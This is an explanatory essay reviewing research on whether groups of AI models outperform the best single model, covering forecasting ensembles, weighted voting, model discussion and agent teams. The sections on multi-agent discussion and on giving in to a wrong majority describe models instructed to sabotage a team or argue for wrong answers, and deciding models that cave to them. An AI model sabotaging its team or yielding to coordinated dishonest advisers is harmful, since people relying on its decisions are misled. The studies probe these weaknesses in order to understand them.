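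## Are several AI models wiser than the best one?

A group can also consist entirely of AI models. Running one more model usually costs far less than hiring another adviser, so people often ask several. The models can be combined in three main ways. They can answer separately, with a formula such as majority vote to combine the answers. They can read and discuss one another's answers. Or one model can divide the task among the others and put their results together.

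Organisations rarely have long records of how well each employee decides, but anyone can test an AI model on a thousand questions and count its correct answers within hours. Users can therefore often pick a good model in advance, so a group of models has to beat a stronger single alternative than most committees do. The group is worth using only if it is more accurate or cheaper than that model.

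### Ensembles in forecasting

A model's test scores can mislead if the answers were in its training data. Forecasts of events that happen after training ends avoid this problem.

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested about twenty language models on 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each model compared every pair of projects and predicted which would raise more. The researchers turned these predictions into rankings and later compared them with the money raised. A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1 with the actual ranking, and a random one about 0.

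Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a correlation of 0.74, and put 79 per cent of the pairs in the right order. Three investors with MBAs scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The pooled ranking of 346 managers scored 0.19.

Combining models hardly helped. Gemini and the second model, GPT-5 Mini, scored 0.77 together, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Every larger ensemble scored below Gemini alone, even one of the top three. Gemini combined with the best investor scored 0.67.

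But nobody knew beforehand that Gemini would win. Anthropic's Claude models did very well on common tests but finished near the bottom of the AI entrants. A user who chose by reputation could therefore have picked badly. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the exercise with 26 new projects, the models' rankings in the two rounds had a correlation of about 0.54. A fairer test would be to choose a model by its results on the first set of projects and compare it with an ensemble on the second.

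The managers also did better than their correlation suggests. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85 per cent as much as the five most successful projects, while the best investor's top five raised 50 per cent as much. The managers were poor at ordering the mediocre projects, but that matters little to someone who wants to back a few big winners.

### Pairs of weaker models

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, were more optimistic about ensembles. They used ForecastBench, a test to which the Forecasting Research Institute keeps adding questions about future events. From its records they formed 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 models that had answered the same questions. They set aside the most accurate model in each group and combined the others in pairs. They used half of the questions to learn how much weight to give each model and the other half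 to test the result.

In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. But each group averaged about 70 pairs, and the best of 70 will look good partly through luck. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28 per cent matched or beat the strongest model when combined with learned weights, and only 6 per cent did when combined with a plain average. The researchers identified the strongest model after the fact, which made the test harder for the pairs.

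A pair may still be a sensible choice if the strongest model is expensive or unavailable. With learned weights, 65 per cent of pairs had a squared error no more than 5 per cent above the strongest model's. Larger ensembles added little. Some combination of three weaker models matched the strongest in 12 groups, but the number fell back to 11 with four or five models.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that two learned methods of combining AI models' forecasts beat every individual model. He asked 15 models for the probability that various statements would turn out to be true, and tested the methods on 94 questions whose answers became known after all the models' training had ended. He scored each forecast by its squared error, so lower is better. The learned methods, a weighting formula and a small neural network, scored 0.241 and 0.264, while a plain average scored 0.313.

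But answering "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.25. Each individual model and the neural network did worse than that, and the best method did only slightly better.

Douven also found a simple formula that scored 0.243. It used only the difference between the forecasts of two models, Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and its probabilities always fell between 27 and 73 per cent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from moderating overconfident forecasts, which would help a single model too. Peng and colleagues checked for this in their own data and concluded that correcting the individual models didn't generally explain the gains.

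Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in all three studies. Such changes also make learned weights less useful, because the weights may no longer fit once a model in the ensemble is updated.

### How much weaker can the second model be?

Whether adding a second model helps depends on how much weaker it is than the first and how often the two make the same mistakes. These two factors explain some of the apparent disagreement between the studies.

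Suppose two models' errors average zero, the second's typical error is k times the first's, and their errors have a correlation of r. The squared error of their plain average, relative to that of the better model, is

(1 + k² + 2rk) / 4

The average beats the better model only if this is less than 1, which requires

k < √(r² + 3) − r

Averaging two models with unrelated errors still helps when the second model's typical error is up to 73 per cent larger than the first's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 30 per cent, and at 0.8 it is 11 per cent. In the Kickstarter tournament GPT-5 Mini was nearly as good as Gemini, so averaging the two did no harm, but most of the other models were much weaker.

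Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If two models picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even models from different companies. Peng and colleagues cite a similar finding from forecasting, where the leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated and somewhat weaker models may add more information.

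Learned weights can make use of a model that would worsen a plain average. Suppose the second model's typical error is 1.5 times the first's and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. A plain average has 41 per cent more squared error than the better model alone. The best weights are about 1.24 for the better model and −0.24 for the weaker one, and they give about 5 per cent less squared error than the better model alone. A negative weight helps because both models tend to err in the same direction, with the weaker one further off, so the difference between their answers gives some indication of the direction of the better model's error.

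Nine of the fifteen models in Douven's study received negative weights. The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with how independent its errors were, and hardly at all with its accuracy. So the formula did more than select the best model.

These results also make it harder to choose a single model by its record. When Douven included questions from before the models' training ended, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of the fifteen. On the 94 newer questions it ranked ninth, while a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from fourteenth to sixth. With only 94 questions, some of the change in rank is chance, but the models were consistently more accurate on events they might have read about.

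### Estimating accuracy without the answers

A group normally needs questions with known answers to weight its members' votes by accuracy. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates AI models' accuracy from how often they agree with one another. The models have to answer many of the same questions, but they don't have to predict one another's answers.

The method is easiest to see with two options. Let x be a model's accuracy and d = 2x − 1, so that d is 1 for a model that is always right and 0 for one that guesses. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they err independently, their rate of agreement A₁₂ satisfies

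2A₁₂ − 1 = d₁ × d₂

With a third model there are three such equations, which together give

d₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the first and second models agree on 74 per cent of questions, the first and third on 58 per cent, and the second and third on 56 per cent. Then d₁² is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12, or 0.64, so d₁ is 0.8 and the first model is right 90 per cent of the time. The same steps, which don't require knowing any of the correct answers, give 80 per cent for the second model and 60 per cent for the third.

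For questions with K options, the best weight for a model's vote is then

w = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

With two options this is Shapley and Grofman's formula.

The estimates can be badly wrong if models share errors. Suppose the second and third models are copies of each other that are right 60 per cent of the time, and the first is still right 90 per cent of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the first model on 58 per cent of questions. The equations then give an accuracy of 100 per cent for the copies and 58 per cent for the best model.

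Ai and colleagues tested their method on three tasks, using four models from different companies. In the first, the models predicted which of two answers people would prefer. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. In the third, they predicted which women would drop out of a telephone programme on maternal health.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
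|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Exam questions | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Maternal health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The weighted vote slightly beat the majority vote on all three tasks and beat the best single model on two of them. When the researchers added four weaker models, the weighted vote became less accurate on all three tasks. With other combinations of models, their best method beat the majority vote by up to 14 percentage points.

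They also tried the surprisingly popular method, which picks the answer that is more common than expected. They proved that, if models err independently and do at least as well as guessing, this method gives the right answer a smaller average lead than majority vote does. The method can correct a misconception that a crowd shares, but models that err independently don't share one. Their own version reverses one step, which in effect gives more weight to models that tend to agree with the rest. For example, if two models are always right and two guess between two options, majority vote ties a quarter of the time, while the reversed method always picks the right answer.

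Real models do share misconceptions. On 13,886 exam questions, at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer. Majority vote was right on only 17 per cent of these questions, and the weighted vote on 25 per cent. The models in these tests, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are well out of date.

### Models that discuss

Discussion might help the models recognise a correct answer, since a formula can't be used to judge their arguments. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put different models in teams of four. The models answered alone, discussed the question for four rounds, and then voted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each of five standard tests: MMLU Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level problems)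 and MATH-500 (mathematics).

| | MMLU Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 83 | 73 | 44 | 14 | 61 |
| Discussion | 86 | 76 | 51 | 28 | 63 |
| Discussion, expert named | 86 | 83 | 60 | 36 | 75 |
| Best single model | 86.5 | 78 | 52 | 29 | 73.5 |
| At least one model right | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79 |

Discussion among models beat a plain vote on every test but never beat the best single model. On four tests it scored within two points of that model, a gap too small to be conclusive with 100 questions. In mathematics it scored 10.5 points lower.

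In the paper, teams of models that knew which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests. They fell about 4 to 24 per cent short of an imaginary chooser who picks a correct model on each question whenever there is one, which is a much harder standard to match than the best single model. The paper's summary reports that teams fell short of their best member by up to 41.1 per cent even when they knew who the expert was, but the published range of 6.3 to 41.1 per cent comes from teams that didn't know, and it also measures them against the imaginary chooser.

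Real teams couldn't get this help, because the researchers chose the expert separately for each question and named a model that had answered correctly if there was one. They didn't tell the team that the expert's answer was right. Following the expert every time would have been the best strategy, but the teams often failed to do so.

Teams of models failed more clearly to match their expert member on tasks from psychology. In one, they ranked 15 items by their importance for the survival of a crew that had crashed on the Moon. One model received NASA's assessment of each item, and the other three had only their general knowledge. The team's ranking errors were 79 per cent larger than the expert's when the team was not told which model was the expert, and 82 per cent larger when it was told. In a similar task about a fire at sea, the errors were 56 and 59 per cent larger. Naming the experts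 helped most when the models chose a student president and each had hidden facts about a different candidate. It reduced the gap from 66 to 17 per cent.

The transcripts suggest that the models compromised too readily. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list, explaining that spacesuits already control temperature. Another model replied that there were good points on both sides and proposed eighth place. On the Moon and student president tasks, teams did worse relative to their expert the more they compromised, and better the more they deferred to it. Pappu and colleagues suspect that companies' efforts to make models agreeable are partly responsible, but didn't test this.

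Compromise also limited the damage a bad member could do. When one model was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the team, results barely suffered. If all members have equal influence, an expert and a saboteur each count for a quarter of the result in a team of four and an eighth in a team of eight. Consistent with this, larger teams fell further behind their expert.

The psychology tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and the five tests used models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since superseded all of these and may be better at deferring when they should.

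### Giving in to a wrong majority

A group that can withstand one saboteur may not withstand several. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that makes the final decision after reading the opinions of five others, like a leader with advisers. They told anywhere from zero to all five advisers to argue for a particular wrong answer.

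With five honest advisers, the deciding model's accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. Most models' accuracy also held up with one or two dishonest advisers, but it collapsed when three of the five argued for the wrong answer. When all five did, Google's Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10 per cent of the time.

Giving in to a majority is often reasonable. If all the models are equally accurate and err independently, four advisers who agree are better evidence than the deciding model's own answer plus one supporter. Here the advisers agreed because of their instructions, and the deciding model had no information about them. Several copies of the same model might agree on a wrong answer without any instructions, and their agreement would look just as convincing.

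Factors that had little to do with the truth also swayed the deciding model. Longer arguments for the wrong answer lowered its accuracy further. More capable advisers persuaded it more, which is reasonable when they are honest but does more damage when they aren't. On several tasks, a model from the Qwen family misled another Qwen model more than the stronger GPT-4o did. The experiments mostly used older models, but Ko and colleagues found a similar weakness in a model trained to reason step by step.

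A user could reduce this risk by having the deciding model record its own answer before it sees the others. A formula could then count that answer as one vote among six. Three advisers with the same wrong answer could still win or force a tie.

### One model in charge

The third design suits long tasks with several steps, such as researching a company or fixing a program. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one AI agent, a model that uses tools and acts in steps, with four kinds of team. Depending on the team, the agents worked separately, discussed the task with each other, reported to a coordinator, or both discussed the task and reported to a coordinator. The study covered six kinds of task and 260 combinations of task, model and design.

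The table shows how often one agent succeeded, and how much higher or lower the success rate was for two of the teams.

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Finding information online | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Crafting items in a game | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
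| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |

The changes are relative, so the 81 per cent gain in finance means success rose from 35 to 63 per cent. Agents that discussed the task with one another gained 75 per cent in finance and lost 42 per cent in the crafting game.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news and regulations while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations. Making a wall in the crafting game is harder to divide because its three steps have to happen in order. A team would have one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, and then spend its effort reporting on work that a single agent could finish almost at once.

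The researchers gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less. The results therefore apply only to dividing a fixed budget, and a team with extra resources might do better. Teams also needed many more turns to coordinate, with about 28 per task for a team with a coordinator compared with about 7 for a single agent.

Teams of AI agents tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could complete about 45 per cent of the tasks by itself. This rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software and command-line work, although each combination had only 20 tasks. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the threshold still applies, today's better models will gain less from working in teams on the same tasks.

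The paper reports that errors grew to 17.2 times the single agent's level when agents worked separately, and to 4.4 times with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, taken from records of what the agents did, not counts of wrong answers. On average, the separate agents failed at 63 per cent of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's 53 per cent. Teams with a coordinator failed about as often as one agent.

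The design with separate agents joined their outputs together without a vote or any check for contradictions, so its poor results are not evidence against voting.

Kim and colleagues also varied which model was in charge. When looking for information online, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong coordinator. Among Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong workers also beat a team made up entirely of strong models, by 42 per cent to 32. Similarly, the scores of Blinder and Morgan's student groups depended more on the average member than on the leader.

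It is hard to say whether any of these teams is worth its price. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 12 papers that introduced tests for AI. Eight of the papers tested agents, and none of those eight reported what the agents cost to run.

### AI crowds and human crowds

An ensemble of models can match some human groups. Douven describes a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 models was about as accurate as that of 925 people on 31 questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI had probably matched the superforecaster median on ForecastBench, which is harder to match than a typical person's forecast.

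Prediction markets have been harder to match. The 15 models in Douven's study had squared errors 1.6 to 2.6 times as large as the market's, even when he used market prices from the date each model's training ended. People in a survey usually forecast once, while traders can react to news and to one another for months. The models couldn't search the web, so systems that can might narrow the gap.

### Mixed groups of people and AI

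People could improve an ensemble of AI models if they make different mistakes from the models, as doctors seem to in diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined doctors' and language models' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and ensembles of models. Doctors and models made different kinds of errors, so one could often supply a diagnosis the other had missed.

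In the Kickstarter tournament, combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's was less accurate than using the model alone. The investor was much weaker than the model, and the combination gave the investor's ranking too much influence. The doctors, by contrast, contributed enough correct diagnoses of their own to make up for their mistakes.

Groups of people and AI models often do worse when a person makes the final choice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. People who are good at a task may also be good at spotting the AI's mistakes, while those who are worse at it may overrule the AI when it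 is right. In the medical study, a formula combined the diagnoses, so no doctor had to decide when to trust a model.
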